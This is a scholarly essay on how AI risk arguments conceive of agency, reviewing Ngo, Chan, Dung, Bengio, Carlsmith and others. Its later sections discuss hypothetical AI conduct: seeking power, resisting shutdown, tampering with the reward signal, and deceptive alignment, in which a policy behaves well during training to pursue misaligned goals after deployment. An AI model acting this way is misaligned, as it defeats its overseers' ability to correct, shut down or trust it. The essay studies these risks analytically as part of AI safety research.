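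### Later lists of traits

Other researchers have since divided agency differently. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), names four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective. The fourth characteristic is long-term planning.

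Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write down what matters. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they don't count these robots as agents, because the robots act only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

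Two of these four characteristics have no counterpart in Ngo's list. Directness of impact depends partly on what people allow a system to do, so a company can increase it by connecting a language model to the company's email, without changing the model. Underspecification depends partly on how much people leave for the system to decide. The paper argues that all four are likely to increase, because automation is profitable, armies want to react faster than their rivals, and building agents brings scientific prestige. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) later adopted the same four characteristics as the source of the risks specific to AI agents.

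Chan and colleagues use these characteristics to argue for different conclusions from Ngo's. They worry about recommender systems that learn to make users easier to engage by changing what they want, and about communities losing the power to decide how to govern themselves. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. None of these harms requires a system that scores highly on all six of Ngo's traits. A recommender needs some sensitivity to the long-term effects of its choices, but it doesn't need to understand that it exists.

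The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is much the same as Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. Intentionality is acting for reasons, which Dung thinks may require an ability to reflect on them.

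On this account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs therefore have no overall ranking. A Go-playing program may plan further ahead than a cat, but the cat acts unprompted and affects the physical world directly, so neither has more agency overall.

Dung also uses the intentional stance, as the test for minimal goal-directedness. Bacteria pass because they reliably avoid harmful conditions. A pocket calculator fails because saying that it wants to get sums right doesn't help anybody predict what it will do. To be highly goal-directed, a system must represent how good different outcomes are and how its actions lead to them, and choose the action with the highest expected value. A system that has only learned which actions tend to work well is less goal-directed. Dung's upper level is close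 to the maximizer of the classical argument, but a system can count as an agent without reaching it.

Bengio and colleagues reduce the list to three "pillars". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, so removing any one should be enough to deal with most categories of that risk. Their list is more useful to engineers than the others because it specifies what to remove. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but would only estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, with no preferences about how the world turns out.

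The proposed design eliminates goal-directedness and also restricts affordances, because each pillar of agency is a matter of degree and some agency might emerge by accident. The paper acknowledges that a user could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers with other software and feeding back the results. The goal would then be in the surrounding software, and the complete system would have all three pillars even though the model had only one or two. Restricting affordances is also hard, because a system confined to one computer can still affect the world through what it tells its operators.

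The lists can disagree about the same system. Dung says that we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Bengio and colleagues deny that such a model has a goal before further training, because matching the data doesn't involve preferring any outcome in the world. So there is no neutral score for "how agentic" a model is. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) accepts this variety and suggests that thinking in terms of many dimensions might be best, instead of looking for a canonical definition.

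### Whether the traits arrive together

Suppose, to simplify, that each of Ngo's six traits is either present or absent, and that an advanced system has an 80% chance of having each one. If the traits are independent, the chance that the system has all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If they always occur together, the chance is 80%. The second premise of Ngo's argument is therefore much more plausible if the traits are closely connected.

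Some traits require others by definition. A system can't judge plans by their outcomes unless it considers plans, and distant effects can't influence its choices unless effects influence them at all. Dung similarly holds that the other four of his dimensions presuppose at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moved entirely at random might affect the world without anyone's help, but it would have no purpose to pursue. Dung otherwise considers the four dimensions conceptually independent of one another.

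Traits that are independent by definition may still have a common cause. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo argued that handling many environments, learning from few examples and acting coherently over long periods are linked. A system can rely on memorized rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but each of these three abilities requires something more general. Chan and colleagues add that agency can emerge from general improvements even if nobody designs it. Large language models became much better at multi-step reasoning when users told them to think step by step, and that ability is useful for long tasks. Dung also expects long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence.

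The best evidence that these traits are separate comes from systems that have some and lack others. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, lists eight dimensions of agency, including influence, coherence, self-preservation and several forms of adaptation to change. The paper notes that route-finders and recommender systems are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive to preserve themselves. The Go program AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than humans do but has far fewer options to choose from. The paper also suggests that humans are a misleading guide because evolution probably selected for all of these dimensions at once in living things, whereas artificial systems need not face much evolutionary pressure. It leaves open whether a smaller set of independent dimensions underlies the rest.

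But these examples are mostly narrow systems, and Ngo's argument is about far more general ones. The arguments for a common cause apply best to abilities such as planning and flexibility, which help with almost any difficult task. They apply less well to consequentialism and scale, which concern what a system uses its abilities for. A system could be very good at predicting what will happen in thirty years without those predictions affecting any of its choices. The case for expecting those two traits depends more on what people will want AI to do. Ngo's example is running a company, which would require an AI to be both able and motivated to choose actions by their consequences years or decades later.

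## Planning with an awareness of power

Ngo's list does not specify which traits a system needs before its goals become dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) concentrated on two traits, making plans and understanding how power would affect those plans. He wanted to avoid relying on models of utility maximization, and thought his analysis was probably closer to Ngo's than to any other existing analysis.

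He focuses on power-seeking because other AI failures should be easier to correct. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. Similarly, an AI system that causes harm without seeking power can use only the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He finds it much harder to see how a failure like that could grow enough to threaten humanity's future.

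### The three properties

Carlsmith calls the systems that worry him APS systems, after three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it uses models of the world to work out how to achieve its objectives, and then carries out the resulting plans.
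- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent accurately enough what gaining or keeping power over humans and the real world would bring about.

Advanced capabilities make a system's power-seeking worth taking seriously, and the other two properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness, are supposed to explain why it would seek power at all. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for capabilities low, so some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

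As a rough test of strategic awareness, he asks whether a system's models could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it plans. If a coffee robot could explain exactly how its off switch works but planned its route with a separate map of the building, it would not be strategically aware.

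### Close enough to planning

A typical example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. People usually describe this as using a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and choosing actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, which are the person's objectives. Whether human brains really work this way is disputed, but Carlsmith doesn't need to settle this. He counts a system as an agentic planner if its behaviour fits this description closely enough to justify using the description to predict what it will do. For example, one doesn't need to know anything about a person's neurons to predict that, if they have decided to fly to San Francisco, they will check when the flight leaves.

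This standard resembles Dennett's intentional stance, which Ngo rejected partly because nobody knows which goals to attribute to a neural network. This difficulty affects Carlsmith less at this stage, because he is only defining what counts as a planner and does not assume that people can easily tell whether a given system is one.

The standard also lets him do without most of what earlier authors assumed about agents. He does not assume that an agentic planner:

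- contains an explicitly represented objective function, as an optimizer does in the definition by Hubinger and colleagues
- maximizes expected utility, or that describing it this way would be helpful
- plans in all circumstances
- has objectives that are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances
- is a single unified system, since many interacting parts that don't plan could together make up a planner
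- has any objectives when nobody has given it a task
- can modify itself or continue learning
- has any particular way of acting on the world, so a system that only answers questions can qualify

Humans would fail several of these conditions. They pull their hands away from hot stoves without planning to, and they want different things at different times.

Without the assumption of a single system, Drexler's proposal to build specialized services instead of agents can still lead to planners, if people connect the services in the right way. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with four programs. The first generates business plans, the second predicts how much they would earn, the third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs are trying to make money for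 the company, though no single program is.

The table applies the conditions to his examples. The entries on strategic awareness for MuZero and AlphaStar extend what he says about AlphaGo.

| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, or robot that twitches at random | No: nothing close to planning with a model of the world | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | No: its models cover only the Go board |
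| MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it | Yes | No: its models cover only the game |
| AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft | Unclear: it may not represent the long-term effects of its moves | No, if its models cover only the game |
| Text generator like GPT-3, an early large language model | Unclear: its outputs don't settle the matter | Only if it uses broad enough models to plan |

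The text generator is the hardest case. If someone asks it for an excellent business plan, it may write one, but generating a plan is different from planning. To count as a planner, it would have to choose its words because of the effects they would have. At the time, Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

Agentic planning is a weaker assumption than the classical examples make. The coffee robot plans and understands its off switch, but it also maximizes a single fixed goal. Like Ngo's traits, though, agentic planning is not strictly weaker than maximizing some utility function, since Shah's twitching robot maximizes one without planning.

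### Why people would build such systems

Many valuable tasks, such as translation, don't seem to require planning, and specialized systems may need little understanding of the wider world. Carlsmith therefore has to argue that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems anyway, and he gives three reasons.

He puts the most weight on usefulness. Running a company or a scientific experiment means getting particular results in a complicated environment, often with little opportunity for trial and error. It helps to predict the results of different actions and choose between them on that basis. Strategic awareness helps too, because a system can't do much in business or politics without understanding other agents and how to influence them. If APS systems turned out not to be especially useful, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort".

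He is also wary of this argument, because he thinks people have a poor record of inferring which abilities an AI will need for a task from the abilities humans use to do it. In 2021, for example, it was unclear whether the systems that played StarCraft or wrote complex code planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning.

His second reason is that training a planner may be the most efficient way to automate a task, even one that doesn't require planning. For example, developers might train general agents that can learn new tasks from very little data, and then specialize them. He compares this to a market where the only affordable wood is flammable, so manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Current methods also make it hard to limit strategic awareness, since developers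 train language models on huge amounts of text about how the world works.

Finally, planning could arise as a by-product. A network trained only to predict text might develop internal planning because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not notice. This is more likely if planning is as useful as the first reason claims, so this reason partly depends on the first.

### From planning to power-seeking

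An APS system isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers didn't intend it and it results from problems with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, even though nobody intended the loss. An employee who steals from the company is closer to what Carlsmith means by misaligned.

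He then connects planning to power through a hypothesis he calls Instrumental Convergence. Suppose an APS system would behave in misaligned ways in some physically possible situations, and that some of this behaviour would come from strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives. He claims that, by default, we should expect the system to also seek power in ways its designers didn't intend in some possible situations. Power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so a system with problematic objectives will usually have some incentive to seek it. Strategic awareness lets the system recognize this incentive, and planning lets it respond.

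One of his illustrations is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI systems played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying hidden and the seekers only for finding them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders, for example, locked away a ramp that the seekers had been using to get over the hiders' walls. This is only modest evidence for the hypothesis, because it is unclear how much the systems planned and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking the objects.

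The hypothesis is weaker than the corresponding step in the classical argument because it is an empirical claim about what to expect by default, and it allows exceptions. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. It might plan carefully how to do this without considering plans to hack into more computers or resist its operators, perhaps because training had discouraged that kind of thinking. Such a system's model of the world would include information about how power would help, and the system would have to keep ignoring it. Carlsmith suspects that producing such a system would be "a delicate dance", but he says it would be great news if it proved easy.

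Another objection is that most humans plan and understand power without trying to acquire much of it. Carlsmith replies that what people do depends on their circumstances. It makes little sense for most people to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. That seems right, but if planners seek power mainly when it is easy to get, the hypothesis can't predict whether an AI system will seek power unless we know how easily that system could get it.

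### Whether "objectives" brings the old assumption back

Carlsmith's argument depends on the system having problematic objectives, but these need not amount to a utility function. He allows objectives to be complicated, short-lived and different in different situations. An agent whose objectives shift in this way may violate the axioms that a utility maximizer satisfies, but it can still carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

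He does need to distinguish what a system is aiming at from what it knows or can do. Otherwise he couldn't tell a trading program that misjudges a price from one that has the wrong objective. He admits that he has no rigorous account of the distinction and doubts that it will always be easy to draw.

The argument also depends on using a system's objectives to predict when it will seek power. If a system would be pursuing a problematic objective in some situation, power would help with that objective, and the system's models let it recognize this, then we should expect it to seek power there. Carlsmith says he tried to define his terms so that such predictions would be valid, which makes the definitions more demanding than they first appear. A system might be close enough to a planner for us to predict how it will book a flight, but not that it will resist being switched off. He warns that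 people could use a weak concept of planning at one point in the argument and a strong one at another. For example, they could point to any system that breaks tasks into steps as proof that planners are coming, then predict that it will seek power as though it met the stronger standard. He thinks this part of the argument is among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

In his footnotes, he considers dropping agency and objectives altogether. Suppose that a system's behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances, and that we should expect this behaviour to generalize to a new circumstance where seeking power would promote the same type of outcome. Then we should expect the system to seek power there. By this reasoning, a grid controller that has kept electricity flowing through every kind of emergency might prevent its operators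 from shutting the controller down in order to keep electricity flowing.

This version doesn't mention what the system wants, but it depends heavily on how the behaviour generalizes. If developers trained the controller both to keep the lights on and to obey its operators, its record is at least as consistent with obeying in the new case as with resisting. Carlsmith argues more generally that the case for expecting power-seeking seems weaker if training selected for the outcome without any observable power-seeking. He doesn't need to assume a utility function and is open to arguing without goals, but he thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on expecting something like agentic planning to develop.

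### The six premises

The complete argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a credence, or subjective probability, assuming the previous premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
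| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but are still superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
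| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will drastically reduce the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

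Other readers reached different figures with the same premises. Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he estimated 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, then about 4% after deciding he had underestimated the fourth premise. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. Nate Soares expected advanced AI considerably sooner, which would raise the probability of the first premise.

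Multiplying many probabilities can also bias the result downward, because people may hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, and each extra premise then lowers the total. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He acknowledged that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

These numbers reflect a weaker assumption about agency. The classical argument treats disempowerment as close to inevitable once a sufficiently capable system has the wrong final goal, but his credences imply only a 26% chance of disempowerment even if the first three premises are true (0.65 × 0.40). Most of the reduction in the total comes from the premises about what planners with strategic awareness will do and whether people can stop them. The second premise, that there will be incentives to build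 such planners, lowers the total only slightly. If it were certain and the other credences stayed the same, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%.

He explains the doubt in his comments on the individual premises. On the third, he thinks training away many power-seeking tendencies may not be that hard, and that testing should reveal many problems before deployment. On the fourth, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and notes that the systems may have limited capabilities or short time horizons. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity losing control of its future. Thorstad argues that the support for the fourth and fifth premises is still inadequate.

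### The conditions Carlsmith added later

"Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (2025), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*, keeps the report's argument at less than half the length. The important changes are in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, a separate essay from the same year. Carlsmith says there that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, as he did in his earlier work. An AI's incentive to seek power has to outweigh everything else the AI cares about, so it isn't enough for some part of its motivation to give it such an incentive.

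In a footnote to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of the essay, Carlsmith lists Ben Garfinkel, Gallow and Thorstad among those who had already raised this objection. He adds that his picture in 2021 already included an AI weighing costs and benefits, but that the criticism and other discussions had made the importance of this weighing clearer to him.

The essay is about "rogue" behaviour, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. It sets out four conditions on the AI's agency, two on its motivation and one on its incentives. The table's last column shows how a coffee robot could fail to meet each one.

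| Condition | In the 2021 report | A robot that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning: it can search for plans, choose between them and execute them | Required | Follows one fixed route |
| Planning-driven behaviour: planning determines what it does in this case | Not required in all circumstances | Can describe a plan for disabling the switch, but acts from habit |
| Execution coherence: it carries out the plan it has chosen | Not stated separately | Starts on the switch, then goes off to clean the kitchen |
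| Consideration of rogue options: its search includes a plan for seeking power | Required the necessary understanding; discussed failures to consider such plans | Understands the switch, but never thinks of disabling it |
| Consequentialism: it cares at least partly about causing some outcome | Implied by pursuing objectives | Cares only about obeying each instruction as it comes |
| Adequate time horizon: it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and use it | Explicitly not assumed of planners | Must deliver within five minutes, and the switch would take ten |
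| Favourable incentives: its best rogue option is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative | Expected by default if its objectives are problematic | Would rather risk failure than lose the switch |

A classical maximizer with one lasting goal carries out its plans, cares about the future and has no competing concerns. Carlsmith does not assume a maximizer, so most of these conditions require such features separately, in weaker forms. For example, the AI needs to care about some outcome, but it can care about many other things too.

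To explain the incentive condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on what he calls satisfaction (how satisfied she is with her present life), ambition (how much she wants the money if she has to live that way), inhibition (how strongly she objects to lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

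To see how the four interact, suppose she values keeping her job at 60 and having the money at 100, her objection to stealing subtracts 20, and failure is worth −50.

- With a 50% chance of success: 0.5 × (100 − 20) + 0.5 × (−50) = 15
- With a 99% chance of success: 0.99 × (100 − 20) + 0.01 × (−50) = 78.7

She stays at her job in the first case and steals in the second. If her objection to stealing subtracted 50 instead of 20, the theft would be worth 49 even with a 99% chance of success, and she would stay. Carlsmith assumes that the AI gives more weight to more likely outcomes, and that one can mostly treat the four attitudes separately. He doesn't assume that the AI calculates expected values strictly or has a consistent utility function.

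This framework also suggests that the classical argument relied on extreme capability as much as on maximization. An AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways would have little reason to fear failure, and it could look for a route that none of its inhibitions ruled out. Even a slight preference for having power could then be enough to motivate a takeover. When takeover is harder, the risk of failure and the AI's inhibitions matter again. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* returns to Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made a paperclip. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its one paperclip, takeover would be much less attractive.

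Even if takeover is easy, an AI that also cares about other things may not attempt it. The same post gives the example of someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would make them slightly more certain of getting the paperclip, but they would have to leave home for a month. One could reply that a powerful enough AI would find a way to have both, but this assumes even more capability.

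Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions by default, or come close, and thinks existing agents already meet several of them in weak forms. Companies want AI systems that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business, and such systems would have to plan, follow through and care about results. He is much less sure that the incentive condition will hold, even for superintelligent agents.

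The time horizon is the hardest of the motivation and agency conditions to assess. In 2021 he argued that people would want AI to take on long-term tasks, such as managing factories or pursuing political aims. He still thinks so, but he now sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future, and many useful tasks are too short to make a large grab for power worthwhile. A long horizon could still arise by accident if, for example, developers trained a system to avoid causing harm and ended up with one that wants to minimize harm centuries from now.

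## Goals represented inside a neural network

Carlsmith's definition of a planner doesn't specify how the system works inside. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, rely on a more specific concept, a goal that a neural network represents internally. They thought most earlier arguments for AI risk used abstract concepts from older approaches to AI, and that the few which discussed neural networks did so informally. They wanted to know whether any version of the argument fits what researchers have learned about trained networks.

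Ngo and colleagues suppose that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks, roughly the way GPT-4 was built, by pretraining one large network and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that such a system will probably learn goals that apply far beyond its training, that some of these goals will probably be misaligned, and that a system with such goals will tend to seek power. They speculate that it could gain enough power to seriously threaten humanity.

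### What counts as an internally represented goal

On their definition, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Those outcomes are its goals. The version that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, splits the definition into three parts:

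- The policy has internal representations of outcomes, meaning high-level features of its environment that it could influence.
- It has internal representations of predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours.

A coffee robot would meet this definition if it represented coffee being on the desk, predicted which routes would get the coffee there, and chose its route accordingly. A robot that had only learned to go left at the stairs and right at the printer would deliver the same coffee without meeting the definition. If somebody locked a door on the usual route, the first robot could look for another way, but the second would have learned nothing that would lead it to do so.

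Requiring a network to contain representations of goals is in one respect a stronger condition than Carlsmith's, which a system can meet if calling it a planner predicts its behaviour well. However, researchers can look for these representations inside the network.

### How PlaNet chooses an action

Goals are easiest to find in a system with separate parts for predicting and evaluating. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet as an example, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built to control simulated bodies from camera images (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). One of its six tasks is to catch a ball in a cup, and it receives a reward only once it catches the ball.

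PlaNet learns three models from experience. One estimates the current state of the environment from past images and actions, a transition model predicts how an action will change that state, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. Every time PlaNet has to act, it goes through the following steps:

1. It estimates the current state.
2. It proposes 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions each.
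3. For each sequence, the transition model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The reward model predicts the reward in each of those states, and PlaNet adds up the predictions.
5. PlaNet keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals and proposes 1,000 new ones that resemble them.
6. After ten such rounds, it averages the best sequences and carries out the first action of the average. Then it looks at the next image and starts planning again from scratch.

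If $\hat{s}_k$ is the state that the transition model predicts after $k$ actions, and $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's prediction, the score of a sequence is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} \hat{r}(\hat{s}_k)$$

Suppose for simplicity that the reward model predicts 1 for every state with the ball in the cup and 0 for every other state. A sequence predicted to catch the ball on the ninth action and keep it there scores 4, one predicted to catch it on the sixth scores 7, and one predicted to miss scores 0. PlaNet will therefore move towards sequences that catch the ball early, although nobody has programmed it with a way to swing the cup.

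PlaNet plans, but it's less clear whether it has goals in the sense of the definition. Ngo and colleagues would count the outcomes its reward model favours as goals if the model has learned to represent them robustly, but they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. A reward model that responded to a caught ball under many conditions would qualify more clearly than one that responded to a patch of the image that usually appeared with a reward.

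Any goal PlaNet has is also short-term. It adds up rewards for 12 actions and leaves out everything afterwards, so preventing a shutdown at the thirteenth action would not increase the total. This design limit would be easy to relax. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the rewards beyond the planning horizon.

### The same thing in a single network

Many systems have no separate reward model to inspect. Instead, a single network takes in an observation and puts out an action. Researchers call such a network model-free because it was built without an explicit model of its environment. Ngo and colleagues argue that it could still meet their definition. Its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input) would have to encode the outcomes, predictions and plans, even though nobody built separate parts for them.

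In a coffee robot of this kind, one pattern of activations might stand for coffee on the desk, and others for what would happen along each route. Later computations would combine these patterns and favour the route that ends with coffee on the desk. No part of the network would serve only as the goal, and the same activations might also help the robot avoid chairs.

In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues consider a stricter definition that would require the policy to make decisions using an internally represented value, reward or utility function over outcomes. Such a policy would be close to the optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues defined. They decided against this definition because it is hard to specify what would qualify. That seems fair, but the word "favoured" in their looser definition raises a similar difficulty, since a researcher still has to find out what makes a network favour one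 outcome over another.

The table compares this condition with two discussed earlier. PlaNet's second and third entries differ because its reward model is clearly an objective that guides a search, whether or not it represents outcomes robustly.

| System | Some utility function fits its behaviour | Searches with an explicit objective | Plans towards an internally represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
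| Robot that only twitches | Yes | No, unless it searches for its twitches | No |
| Robot with a learned habit for every situation | Yes | No | No |
| PlaNet | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its reward model represents outcomes robustly |
| Single network that predicts outcomes and favours some | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Assuming that a policy favours some set of outcomes is also much weaker than assuming that it has a utility function, as the classical argument does. The policy doesn't need to assign a number to every outcome or have a preference between every pair, and it can have conflicting goals, as people do.

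### From goals to broadly scoped goals

Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. To argue that an AI's goals pose a serious threat, Ngo and colleagues need those goals to be broadly scoped, meaning that they apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They also count a goal as broader if it still applies when the policy could achieve it to an extreme extent, or when the policy has only a small chance of making a difference.

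Ngo and colleagues expect such goals mainly because trained networks increasingly perform well on inputs unlike those in their later training. They expect that networks do this by learning robust concepts that still apply to the new inputs. If a network's goals are made of the same concepts, the goals will carry over too. Ngo's 2020 report already described goals as generalized concepts.

The example they find most striking is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned some general representation of obedience. A more advanced system might likewise keep following instructions that take longer, require different strategies or are more ambitious than any in its training. People extend their goals in a similar way. Humans evolved to seek approval from those around them, and some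 now seek it from millions of strangers or from later generations, using methods their ancestors never had, such as social media.

Another reason the paper gives is that developers may train systems directly on long tasks, such as scientific research or running an organization. Training may also favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time".

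The French example is good evidence that a learned tendency can spread to new inputs, but weak evidence that a learned goal will extend over long periods, because a model that obeys a request in French can still finish the request and stop. The paper also cites networks that learned to solve short algorithmic problems and could then solve longer ones. This is more relevant, but a network that can work on a longer problem needn't favour any outcome that comes after it. The tendency that spread in InstructGPT was also one the developers wanted. If obedience generalizes as well as other goals do, broad scope could make a system safer.

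An endnote in the paper relies on the older assumption about agency. It cites Yudkowsky's argument that more intelligent agents will come closer to obeying expected utility theory, and that such agents can't keep their goals restricted in scope. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, such an agent would keep making larger plans to become more certain that it had succeeded. Unlike the reasons in the main text, this one depends on the coherence argument, so it has the problems that Shah and Thornley found in that argument.

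### Three routes to misaligned goals

A policy can fail in a new situation by acting incompetently, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization, or by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which they and others call goal misgeneralization. Their example of goal misgeneralization is an experiment in which agents received rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agents with more keys than boxes, the agents still skilfully collected keys, most of which they did not need.

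The two failures need different remedies. A better transition model would probably make a system like PlaNet more competent in new situations. But if the system's reward model were systematically wrong, a better transition model could make matters worse, because the system would plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome.

To predict which goals a policy will learn, Ngo and colleagues use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, it is more likely to learn goals that go more consistently with reward. They give three reasons why a misaligned goal might do so:

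- Misspecified reward: the people or programs that assign rewards make the same mistake across many tasks. If human supervisors reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, being convincing brings more reward than telling the truth, and the policy may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible.
- Fixation on the feedback mechanism: the policy learns a goal about the physical process that delivers the reward, such as making the supervisor record a high number. This can happen even if every reward is correct, since tampering with the record would bring a high reward whatever the supervisor is trying to encourage.
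- Spurious correlation: something that isn't the point of the tasks happens to go along with success. Many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring resources as a goal of its own.

In another experiment, human supervisors rewarded a policy for grasping a ball with a simulated claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. This shows that the first kind of mistake in the reward happens and can produce this behaviour. It doesn't show that the policy had learned a goal of deceiving people, because it may have learned only where to put the claw.

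Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training would remove many spurious correlations. But they describe how a misaligned goal could survive further training if the policy has situational awareness, meaning it can use knowledge about itself, its training and its overseers when choosing what to do. If the policy cares only about the next moment, it will do what its misaligned goal favours and get a low reward, and training will change it until it stops. If it cares about the distant future, it has a reason to behave well throughout training, because that makes people more likely to deploy it and training less likely to change its goal. It can then pursue the goal after deployment. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. On this account, a misaligned goal with a long horizon could be harder to train away than the same goal with a short one, so much of the argument depends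 on the case for broad scope.

### Several goals in one policy

A policy could also learn misaligned goals together with goals that keep it from acting on them. Ngo and colleagues grant that, with luck, AGIs will learn aligned goals that prevent serious misbehaviour even in new situations. They doubt we can rely on this, and give the example of a policy that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours and it considers a very wide range of ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by its standards but dishonest by ours.

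The reply works best if the policy searches hard for ways to make money and treats honesty as a filter on the results. Ngo and colleagues say as much when they describe the problem as one for an AI that "strongly optimizes" a misaligned goal. But their definition of a goal doesn't imply such a hard search. A policy that wants a decent income and also cares about honesty for its own sake might never look for the loophole. The argument here seems to assume some of a maximizer's relentlessness, which the definition leaves out.

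### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers have found the separate parts of the definition in several networks, but evidence of concepts or plans is not always evidence of goals. Ngo and colleagues cite a network that learned to play a capture-the-flag video game and had a neuron that became active when the other team took its flag. The chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human experts use, such as king safety. Both networks represent features that matter to winning, but a commentator who didn't care who won would also represent those features.

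The best evidence about planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Thinking ahead helps because a wrong move can make a level impossible, for instance by getting a box stuck. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained model-free networks that played Sokoban very well and did better when given extra computing time before moving. The networks may have been planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb could also have produced this behaviour.

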